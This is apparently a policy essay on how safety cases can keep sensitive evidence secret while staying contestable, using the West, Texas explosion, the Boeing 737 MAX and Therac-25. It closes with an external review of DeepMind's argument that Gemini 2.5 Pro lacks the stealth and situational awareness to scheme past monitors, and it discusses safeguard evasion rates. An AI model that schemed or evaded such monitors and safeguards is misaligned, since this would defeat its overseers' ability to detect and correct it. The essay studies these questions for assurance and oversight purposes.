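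Restricting documents to reading rooms had little to do with the 2013 explosion in West, Texas, though people often cite it as an example of the harm secrecy does. The chemical that exploded, ammonium nitrate, was not on the list of chemicals that risk management plans covered. The company had filed a plan for another chemical, ammonia, and the worst case in that plan was a gas leak. A resident who read it would have learned about the danger from the ammonia, but not from the ammonium nitrate.

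A different law did cover ammonium nitrate. Congress passed it in 1986, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. It requires American companies to file yearly inventories of hazardous chemicals with state and local emergency planners and the fire department. The West company had told the state that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. Residents could have requested the inventory, but they would have needed to know that it existed and that the chemical could explode in a fire.

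Some of the firefighters knew that the building held fertiliser, and one of those who died worked for the company. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that the fire department had no plan for a fire at the site and that the responders did not understand the danger of an explosion. The presence of the fertiliser was already on file, but the responders also needed to be told that ammonium nitrate can detonate in a fire and that they should evacuate the area and keep back.

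The inventory law lets a company ask officials to withhold the exact location of a chemical on its site, while the chemical's name and approximate quantity remain available. This keeps useful information from thieves and saboteurs while depriving the neighbours of very little.

Texas then restricted access to the inventories anyway. In 2014, the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state health department could refuse requests for them, because a state security law protected information that might help terrorists. The ruling came a year after 15 people died beside a stockpile few of them understood, and it took away Texans' easiest way to find others. Abbott suggested that residents could ask the companies directly. Critics pointed out that a company might not answer, and that a family could not realistically visit every warehouse in town.

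Abbott had reason for concern, because ammonium nitrate has been used in bombs, including the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. In 2016 federal investigators concluded that someone had started the fire in West deliberately, although others dispute this and the investigators had made no arrest. But farm suppliers sell fertiliser openly, so a local criminal is unlikely to need an inventory to find it, and the ruling mainly kept the information from people who had no other reason to know it.

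### What residents can ask for in 2026

The explosion in West, Texas, led to years of changes to the federal rules. In January 2017 the EPA widened plants' duty to inform the public, and in 2019, under a new president, it withdrew much of that. In 2024 it adopted a compromise that lets people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant ask it for information about its chemicals, accident history and emergency arrangements. The plant has 45 days to respond. The EPA also restored an online tool that shows the parts of the risk management plans that are not secret.

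The EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and removed the online tool the following month. The rule had given plants until May 2027 to start answering requests, so residents could not yet rely on it in 2026. The worst-case scenarios remain subject to the reading-room rules that the EPA and the Justice Department wrote in 2000.

### What would carry over to AI

British reactor assessment works despite its secrets because the regulator has experts who can test the argument themselves. The Office for Nuclear Regulation covered 21 technical disciplines and cross-cutting topics in the last stage of its UK HPR1000 review, and it can commission its own analysis of a design. AI regulators only partly meet this condition. The EU's AI Office receives full model reports from companies that signed its code of practice, but it needs enough specialists to challenge them. Britain's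 AI Security Institute has specialists but no legal power to demand documents. Even if the attorneys general of California and New York obtained the full text, they have no obvious staff to review it. Charging companies for the review, as nuclear regulators do, would pay for some of the specialists needed.

A reactor design also stays largely fixed while regulators assess it. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), an approval lasts ten years, and if the company changes the design, ONR may have to reassess the affected parts. OpenAI's three releases between June and September 2026 came within four months, whereas ONR allows a year for agreeing the scope of a review. AI developers can also adjust their filters between releases. A four-year assessment would be useless for AI systems, but reassessing only what has changed might be useful, provided the developer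 can show which claims each change affects.

The number of cases also affects how closely a regulator can review each one. Four reactor designs completed the British review between 2007 and 2022, so ONR could assign dozens of people to each. Nobody could do that for 15,000 American chemical plants, and the neighbours had to do more of the checking with less access. Frontier AI resembles the reactors because only a few companies develop the most capable models. But reviewers would have to check every platform that a model runs on, and they couldn't keep up if anyone could download its weights.

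Someone who reads about a weak fence at a nuclear or chemical site still has to travel there and get past the guards. AI regulators can't rely on that protection, because someone who reads about a weak filter can try it from home. The people at risk from a chemical plant also live nearby, which is why the EPA could give special access to everyone within six miles. A misused AI model could harm people anywhere, so an AI regulator would have to choose readers for their expertise and independence rather than where they live.

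## What happened when safety information was withheld in the Boeing 737 MAX?

British nuclear regulators read a reactor's full safety case before the public sees an edited one, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, was not fully informed about the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told one FAA office about an important change to the aircraft's flight-control software but did not tell another office. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA later received Boeing's documents on the repaired aircraft, but the courts let it keep most of them from the public.

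### What MCAS did

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings than those of earlier 737s. This made the nose pitch up during a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew manoeuvre. Airline pilots would not expect to fly this turn in normal service, but certification tests include it, and the FAA could have refused to approve the aircraft if Boeing had not addressed the problem.

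Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Sensors on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

At first MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended that range down to about 20%, according to the statement of facts in the Justice Department's 2021 agreement with the company. MCAS could then activate at nearly any speed the aircraft flew, including around take-off and landing, when there is little height in which to recover. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in March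 2016 the programme's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on readings from only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the malfunction and stop it, and federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds.

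### The two flights

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer control. The plane landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention using the switches.

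The next crew therefore didn't know what had saved the aircraft the day before. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The committee took these accounts from the Indonesian investigators' final report and the Ethiopian investigators' interim report.

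Poor maintenance probably contributed to the first crash. Indonesian investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented the sensor's installation, because the pictured aircraft was a different one. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor. But a safe design has to allow for sensor failures.

### Who knew what

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". This was direct evidence against the four-second assumption, although one test can't establish how long most pilots would take. In a safety case, it would count as a rebutting defeater. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result with the FAA or the airlines, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that it did not share it with them.

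At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. According to the minutes, calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees who agreed was an authorized representative, whom the FAA allows to check Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf.

In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness. Four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". The pressure may have continued after the crashes. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations and for interfering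 with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

Two groups at the FAA had to approve the MAX. One judged whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing told the airworthiness staff that MCAS could now activate at lower speeds, but did not tell the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which it had briefed on the original, narrower version in June 2015.

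Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training group from asking for more training. The company wanted a requirement no stricter than "Level B", which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" would have required sessions in a full-flight simulator, and airlines that already flew 737s would have had less reason to choose the MAX over the new Airbus. In 2014 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX wrote that if the company lost Level B, he would take the blame for costing Boeing tens of millions of dollars.

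Within hours of the March 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. In August the training group provisionally approved Level B, still believing that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns.

The chief technical pilot led the team responsible for keeping the training group informed, but he seems to have learned of MCAS's wider speed range by accident. On 15 November 2016, eight months after managers approved the redesign, he was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them.

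From then on, both men knew that the training group had outdated information. A week later, Boeing returned the group's draft report and proposed deleting the reference to MCAS, saying the system operated outside normal flight conditions. The chief technical pilot repeated the request in January 2017. The final report, published that July, required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

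The manuals and training materials that airlines received also left out MCAS, so their pilots did not know it existed. On most MAX aircraft, an alert meant to tell the crew when the two sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing knew this and kept delivering the aircraft without telling the FAA or pilots.

The training group learned about the wider speed range only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018 and proposed changes to the software, but the MAX kept flying while the FAA evaluated the changes. When the second crash happened four months later, pilots had some warning, but it evidently was not enough to make up for the design.

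Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about the report's broader criticisms of Boeing's culture. Its account of what information the training group lacked is more reliable, because Boeing admitted it in the criminal case.

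### How the criminal case ended

In the 2021 agreement, Boeing accepted responsibility for a conspiracy by two of its technical pilots to defraud the FAA's training group. The company never stood trial, and a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. The agreement's statement of facts is therefore better evidence of what Boeing told the FAA than of what the two pilots intended.

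The Justice Department had agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met conditions that included running an effective programme to prevent fraud. In May 2024 it decided that Boeing had failed to meet them, according to its case page, *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department agreed to withdraw the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited the risk that a jury would acquit the company.

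O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Newsmax reports. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that in May the court declined to rehear the families' challenge because it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. The deal included a $444.5 million fund for the victims' families, about $1.3 million for each person killed. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reported that payments were about to start.

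### The lawsuit over the repaired aircraft

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed the software and hardware, revised the manuals and proposed new pilot training. The FAA published a summary of its review, but FlyersRights, a passengers' group, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the documents behind it. The FAA found more than 100 relevant documents, released some, and withheld or redacted most. It relied on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that someone outside the government has supplied.

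In *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc et al v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021), Judge Kollar-Kotelly ruled for the FAA. She held that the documents' importance to the public was irrelevant under Exemption 4, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021*. FlyersRights appealed and lost. Judge Tatel's opinion for the appeals court in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) rejected four arguments.

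FlyersRights accepted that Boeing normally kept this kind of information private, but argued that public promises of openness had ended any expectation of secrecy. The head of the FAA had told Congress that transparency was key to restoring trust in the aircraft, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The court found these statements too general because neither was an explicit commitment to release the disputed documents. A company can therefore promise openness in an interview and still claim confidentiality when somebody asks for the evidence.

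Exemption 4 covers only information from outside the government, so the group also argued that it did not protect four documents containing the FAA's own comments. The court let the agency withhold two of the documents completely and redact the other two, because the comments would have revealed Boeing's technical data and methods. Such comments matter to critics because they can show where the regulator had doubts. Britain's nuclear regulators have shown that a regulator can often describe a doubt without revealing the underlying design.

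FlyersRights also argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become a kind of secret law, since the FAA had accepted them as meeting its rules. The court disagreed because Boeing had developed the methods specifically for the MAX and they did not bind anyone else. But a method that is too specific to count as law can still determine whether an aircraft flies. An AI developer's way of calculating misuse risk could likewise be specific to one company and still determine whether a model is released.

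The last argument was that the FAA could have released more by separating the harmless passages from the confidential ones. Courts presume that agencies have done this unless the requester has evidence otherwise, which is hard to find without seeing the documents. The FAA said that more careful redaction would have released only meaningless fragments. Boeing objected even to releasing some tables of contents, which it said offered "a roadmap" to its methods. But FAA specialists reviewed Boeing's objections and disagreed with some, and Boeing withdrew those.

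Six aviation safety experts filed a brief in support of FlyersRights. Like other outsiders, they could read the FAA's conclusions and a description of the repairs, but not the withheld technical data or Boeing's methods for proving that the repaired aircraft met the rules. Without these, an outside engineer could judge whether a change sounded sensible but could not check whether the tests covered the right failures or whether Boeing had again assumed too much about pilots. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* uses the MAX files as an example of company information that could show the public whether a regulator is doing its job.

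The ruling does not show that the withheld documents contain a mistake, and the court was not deciding whether the aircraft was safe. Boeing's commercial concern may have been genuine, since rivals have to satisfy the same regulator and could save money by copying Boeing's methods. But no one in the case had to weigh that commercial harm against the benefit of an independent check on an aircraft that the FAA had already wrongly approved once. The trade-secret grounds in the American AI laws do not require anyone to weigh the two either.

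### What hospitals heard about the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died of their injuries. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had relied on software for some protections that earlier models had built into the hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) reconstructs what the company told its customers.

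A patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained skin damage after treatment in December 1985. AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL had already investigated an overdose in Ontario that summer and modified machines because of it.

In March 1986, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient in Tyler, Texas. The hospital's physicist recalled asking the manufacturer, AECL, about other overexposures and being told it knew of none. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, the hospital put the machine back into service, and a second patient received a fatal overdose in April. The physicist and the machine's operator then worked out that editing the treatment settings quickly could trigger the fault. If they had known about the earlier accidents, they would have had good reason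 to start looking in March.

### Secrecy that did not protect anyone from attack

The facts that Boeing withheld about MCAS would have been of little use to a saboteur. Someone who knew its speed range or the result of the ten-second test would still have needed physical access to the aircraft to interfere with a sensor. The Therac-25's accident history would have been no more useful. Boeing kept MCAS out of the training report to save money, and later opposed releasing its documents because competitors might benefit. So neither the 737 MAX nor the Therac-25 is evidence against the argument that secrecy slows attackers down.

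The 737 MAX crashes are relevant mainly to the assumptions in a safety case. Boeing's argument depended on pilots reacting quickly, and the people who could have challenged that did not have the result of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report also withheld the basis for a central assumption, that weapon makers would need prolonged help. Anthropic had a security reason that Boeing lacked, but someone with access should still look for comparable evidence against its assumption.

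That person does not have to be a member of the public. The FAA's training group could have required more training if it had known how MCAS had changed, and Boeing could have told it in confidence. But the FAA's airworthiness staff knew about the wider speed range, and the FAA still certified the aircraft. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if one team assessed what a model can do, another assessed its safeguards, and neither saw the whole argument.

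Boeing's June 2015 briefing to the training group correctly described the original design of MCAS, but the company later changed the software without correcting the briefing. AI developers can change their filters much faster, so a reviewer should specify which version of the safeguards an approval covers and under what limits, and the developer should have to report any change to either.

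## How can a safety argument be written so that its secret parts are separable?

If a developer divides its safety case into parts and states what each part requires from the others, it can guard against outdated approvals like the one Boeing obtained. It can also move sensitive evidence into a restricted annex while still letting outsiders see which public claims depend on that evidence.

### Modules, references and contracts

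Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of diagram in which boxes hold claims and arrows show which claims and evidence support them. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), explains how to split a large argument into modules. Modules help authors cope with complexity and change, and the standard also lists privacy among the reasons for showing outsiders only part of a module.

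A module's author marks some of its contents as public. These contents and any claims that need support from elsewhere form the module's interface. The author can also publish a narrower interface for a particular audience, but it should still include each claim's context (the conditions and assumptions under which the claim holds), because without it the claim looks broader than it is.

An author relies on a claim from another module by using an "away goal", which repeats the claim word for word and names the module that argues for it. In doing so, the author also asserts that the two modules' conditions are compatible.

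A contract records how one module supports another, which is especially useful when the claim on offer differs from the claim that needs support. SCSC sets out four checks:

1. Does the claim on offer match the claim that needs support, fully or in part?
2. Are the conditions attached to the two claims compatible?
3. Does everything the modules refer to exist in the other module's interface?
4. Is the support sufficient?

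In SCSC's example of a failed contract, one module depends on a property holding seven days a week, but the other establishes it only for Monday to Friday. The contract is therefore invalid, even if the weekday evidence is excellent.

An outsider with both interfaces can do the first three checks and part of the fourth, but these checks don't show whether a hidden module supports its claim. SCSC makes the module's author responsible for an accurate interface. For a restricted annex the author is the developer, so someone else who has read the annex needs to confirm that the interface is accurate.

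### What a summary claim should contain

A summary claim publicly states what a restricted annex establishes, and it serves the same purpose as an away goal. "Our safeguards performed well in testing" would be too vague to support an argument. The table shows an invented summary claim with five fields.

| Field | Example | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4 of the assistant, text requests only, in the developer's own app | Whether the claim covers the product they use |
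| Date | Tests in March 2026; the claim lapses after six months, or sooner if the filters change | Whether the claim still applies |
| Method | 400 attempts by testers who had a full description of the safeguards | How hard the testers tried |
| Result | Evasion rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence | Whether the annex shows enough to support the conclusion |
| Reviewer | A named laboratory, paid by the developer, that read the whole annex | Whether anyone outside the company has checked |

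*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how easily a safety argument's scope can be left unclear. Six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. The developer had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. These gaps were in a public document. A reader with only a summary claim would be worse off, because the missing definitions might be in the annex.

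The same reviewers asked developers to justify how long a safety case stays valid and to state what behaviour would invalidate it. An expiry date alone is a poor limit if the model may improve before that date. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case.

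Some conditions have to be public because outsiders must meet them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects factory workers by their body heat. The camera's safety argument assumes that clothing doesn't hide the heat, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear. Similarly, if an AI developer's argument assumes that business customers keep logging switched on, the developer has to tell them so, even if it withholds what the logs are used to detect.

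### A worked case

Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk of misuse as

risk per year = serious attempts × chance of evading the safeguards × chance that an evasion leads to harm

It publishes an estimate of 200 serious attempts a year, a 0.5% chance that an evasion leads to harm, and a tolerance of 0.05 harmful events a year, or one every 20 years. It withholds the chance of evasion, which is 2%. (The figures are invented, and the formula is simpler than the model of Clymer and colleagues, which accounts for the time that evasion takes.)

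Someone with access to the annex can calculate the risk:

200 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.02 events a year

That is one event every 50 years, well within the tolerance. A reader without the annex has no evidence that the safeguards stop anyone, and may assume that every attempt succeeds:

200 × 1 × 0.005 = 1 event a year

This is 20 times the tolerance. The public evidence alone doesn't support the conclusion, so the case depends on the withheld evidence and the redaction is material.

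The same test works for other arguments. A reader replaces each withheld item with the least favourable value that the public evidence allows, then checks whether the conclusion still holds. If the developer could show that it faced only eight serious attempts a year, the risk would be 0.04 even with no working safeguards, so the developer could withhold the evasion rate without weakening its case. Public evidence about the safeguards can also rule out the worst values. If independent testers had credibly reported evading the safeguards in 10% of attempts, a reader could use that figure instead of 100%. The risk would then be 0.1, still twice the tolerance.

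The reader can also work backwards from the tolerance to find out what the annex has to show:

0.05 ÷ (200 × 0.005) = 0.05

The evasion rate must be at most 5%. A reviewer has to confirm this, and can do so without disclosing that the measured rate is 2%. Stating that the testing was "rigorous" would not be enough, because rigorous testing might have found a rate of 10%.

A reviewer who confirms the 5% limit makes the developer's claim that the risk is within tolerance more credible, but gives attackers almost no new information. Anyone who believes that claim can already calculate that the evasion rate must be 5% or less.

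Critics can still dispute the public figures. If a critic thinks 400 attempts a year is more realistic, the evasion rate must be at most 2.5%, and the reviewer's confirmation that it is at most 5% is no longer enough. The critic can then ask the reviewer whether the rate is at most 2.5%, and in this example the answer would be yes.

### When the secret figure is uncertain

The developer's 2% comes from a test, and its reliability depends on the size of the test. One evasion in 50 attempts and eight in 400 both give 2%. The usual way to allow for chance is to calculate an upper limit at 95% confidence, which is the evasion rate at which a result at least this good would turn up only one time in 20. The limit is about 9.1% for the smaller test and 3.6% for the larger.

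| Test result | Measured rate | Upper limit | Yearly risk at the upper limit | Within the tolerance of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 evasion in 50 attempts | 2% | 9.1% | 0.091 | No |
| 8 evasions in 400 attempts | 2% | 3.6% | 0.036 | Yes |

A reviewer should therefore confirm the upper limit as well as the measured rate. With the smaller test, the sentence "testers evaded the safeguards in 2% of attempts" would be true but would not show that the real rate is at most 5%.

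These limits assume that the attempts were independent and resembled what real attackers would do. If the testers tried eight techniques 50 times each, the 400 attempts provide little evidence about a ninth technique. Attackers would also repeat whatever worked, whereas the testers may have spread their effort evenly. A reviewer has to look for such problems in the annex, because the number of attempts doesn't reveal them.

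The public figures may be uncertain too. If there could be as many as 300 attempts a year, and the chance of harm after an evasion could be as high as 1%, the evasion rate would have to be below about 1.7%, and even a true rate of 2% would be too high. A developer should publish a range for each public figure and calculate the limit from the unfavourable end of each range. Combining several pessimistic figures may overstate the risk, but readers can see how much of the safety margin depends on the more optimistic ones.

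### When withheld evidence undermines a public premise

An annex may also contain evidence against the public part of the argument. Suppose its monitoring records show 600 serious attempts last year instead of the published 200. The yearly risk is then 600 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.06, which is over the tolerance. If the developer asked a reviewer only about the evasion rate, the reviewer could truthfully confirm that it was below 5%, and the public would accept a case that fails.

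A conflict between public and secret evidence can also be harder to spot. The published 0.5% chance of harm might be an average for everyone who makes a serious attempt. If the annex shows that only the most experienced testers got past the safeguards, the people who get past them in real life are probably also better than average at using what they obtain. If their chance of causing harm is 2%, the risk is 200 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.08. Both the published and secret figures may be accurate for what they measure, but multiplying them gives the wrong answer, and only someone who sees both can notice.

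In SCSC, an author can record such conflicts by drawing a "challenges" arrow from a piece of evidence to any claim and marking the claim as defeated. But SCSC's list of what a module's interface contains omits challenges to claims in other modules, so a developer could publish every item on the list and still give the public no sign that the annex contradicts the main argument. The 2021 edition, which introduced the challenge arrows and expanded the rules for modules, acknowledges that its guidance does not clearly cover how the new features interact.

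The reviewer should therefore also confirm that nothing in the annex contradicts or weakens a public premise. If something does, the developer can often correct the premise without revealing the source. In the example, it could replace "200 attempts" with "up to 600". Readers could then calculate that the evasion rate must be at most about 1.7%. The measured rate of 2% would now be too high, so the developer would have to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

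SCSC leaves experts to judge how much losing one claim weakens the claims above it. A conclusion supported by three separate lines of evidence may still hold if one is lost. The worked case has no such redundancy, because each of the three figures directly changes the result.

### Structures and combinations that reveal the secret

An argument's outline can give attackers clues, as can the heading above a redacted passage. If the argument has six modules for one platform and one for another, attackers may guess which platform worried the developer more.

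SCSC suggests publishing a claim under an alias to avoid exposing the structure behind it. A special-purpose interface also needn't show which inner module a claim came from. But a neutral title such as "Annex C" gives critics less to question than an informative one would, as with Anthropic's untitled appendix. A reviewer should therefore have the key that links each alias to the real module, and check that the neutral titles don't hide the absence of an entire subject.

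Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. In the worked case, the developer must not publish the total risk of 0.02 alongside its other figures, because anyone could divide it by 200 × 0.005 and recover the secret 2%. The developer can safely publish only that the total is below 0.05.

Averages have the same problem. Suppose an assistant runs on three platforms with equal numbers of serious attempts. The developer publishes an overall evasion rate of 2%, and two of the platforms each advertise a rate of 1%. The third must have a rate of 4%, so attackers know which platform to target. No single company disclosed that rate, and the developer might not notice the disclosure unless it also read its partners' publications.

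A reviewer who answers too many questions can also leak a figure. If the reviewer confirms that the evasion rate is at most 2.5% but won't confirm that it is at most 1%, readers learn that it probably lies between the two. Readers who know the size of the test can work out more. In a test with 400 attempts, a 95% upper confidence limit of 5% or less on the evasion rate means there were at most 12 evasions.

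Before publishing a new figure, a developer should have someone collect everything already public, including older editions and partners' documents, and try to work out the withheld figures. This person should not have seen the annex, because someone who knows the figures can't easily judge how hard they are to work out. The developer and the reviewer can also agree in advance on a few questions, based on the tolerance and the plausible range of public figures. Critics would still get the answers they need most, but nobody could narrow down the secret by asking about one value after another.

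Some leakage is acceptable. An attacker who infers that the safeguards are strong is less of a concern for the developer than one who infers which platform is weakest.

### Summary claims that go too far, and versions that drift apart

A condition deep inside a module can narrow the module's top claim. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, gives an example from aircraft software. One module has to show that applications can't communicate with each other in unintended ways. The top claim of another module is that the computer keeps applications in separate partitions, but a condition lower in that module limits its argument to two partitions, p and q. Anyone who read only the top claim would think it covered every partition.

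The conditions that limit a safety claim are likely to appear in the lower levels of the argument, which a restricted annex hides. The summary claim might refer to "the assistant" when the testers used only English or only one platform. The reviewer should trace the claim down to the evidence and list every condition that narrows it, and the developer should add those conditions to the public scope. If a condition is too sensitive to publish, the developer can make the public claim narrower than it needs to be.

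A summary claim can also become false after the developer writes it, as Boeing's briefing did. If the developer tests its filters in March and relaxes them in May without updating the claim, readers will think the March result describes the current filters, even if the reviewer made no mistake.

SCSC recommends giving each module its own identifier and version number. It suggests keeping a single index of the versions that belong together. If every module cited exact versions of the others instead, one change could force the authors to revise them all. An AI developer could publish such an index, listing the versions of the public argument, the annex, the model and the safeguards. Readers would then see whether the safeguards had changed since the reviewer last read the annex. The index would need to cover each platform separately, since a partner might install an update late.

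### What companies have tried

Manufacturers and their suppliers also have to combine safety arguments, sometimes without sharing everything. In 2006 Britain's Ministry of Defence funded a group of aerospace companies, including BAE Systems and General Dynamics, to develop a modular safety argument for an aircraft system. Fenn and colleagues report that the contracts between modules were difficult to use. The original method recorded each contract in a table, but the companies were unsure what to put in the table, and it had no space to explain why one claim supported another. They replaced the tables with small arguments in the same notation as the rest of the safety case.

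The aerospace companies also found that whoever assembled the full argument might need to see private claims in a supplier's module and ask the supplier to make some of them public, since only a module's owner could change what was public. Matching the modules' conditions remained unsolved, because independently written modules rarely describe their conditions in the same terms. The project tested whether engineers could work with modular arguments, but did not test whether the private parts stayed secret.

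Other proposals address the exchange of information. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, describe a "Digital Dependability Identity", a machine-readable description of how dependable a component is, which companies could use throughout a supply chain. They demonstrate the idea with safety certificates that hold only under stated conditions. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (2020) recommends that every security case have a named owner, even if it consists of several smaller cases. It adds that using a security case in legal proceedings would require a disclosure process to assemble material from different owners.

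Hiding the inside of a module also has a disadvantage for safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* points out that organisations know different things and can therefore find different counterarguments. A carmaker might spot a problem in a sensor supplier's argument that the supplier's own engineers had missed. If an AI developer shows its annex to only one laboratory, it gets only the objections that laboratory can think of.

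Companies may be more willing to share than this suggests. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) found in interviews that software vendors could be fairly open with the evaluators who certify their products, and used protective measures when the two sides did not yet trust each other. One interviewee kept an encrypted copy of vendors' source code in case of a court dispute. A reviewer of an AI safety case could similarly keep a sealed copy of the annex, so the developer couldn't quietly replace it after an accident.

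Cryptography might remove the need to show some of the evidence to anyone. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. FDD's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), from an American think tank, describes a pilot that modelled three oil and gas companies reporting on 38 real software vulnerabilities to an imaginary government observatory. The technology company VIA built and ran the proof system, and FDD did the analysis. The vulnerabilities were already public, so the pilot demonstrated the method without putting any real company's secrets at risk.

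An AI developer could perhaps use such a proof to show that the evasion rate in a sealed set of test records is below 5%. But a person would still have to judge whether the records are genuine, whether the testers were skilled and whether they had tried enough different techniques.

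## What can outsiders contest without seeing the secret parts?

Outsiders can examine what a developer publishes about its safety case, and they can test the product. The best evidence of how much they can contest using the published text comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Stephen Barrett and colleagues. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's safety case, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on public documents.

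### What the reviewers found

DeepMind argued that a model used inside the company could cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) only if it could both hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can (stealth) and understand its own circumstances (situational awareness). DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that the model fell short.

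The reviewers had no definition of "severe harm", so they settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

They also had to work out what system the claim covered, because DeepMind had not said whether it meant the model alone or also the software, memory and tools around it. They drew a system with 11 components, including monitors, logs and the people who approve the model's work. DeepMind's tests examined only the language model, but the other components can make up for what it lacks. For example, an employee might give the model details of the company's network that it could not have found on its own.

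The premise that a model needs exceptional stealth rests on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper.

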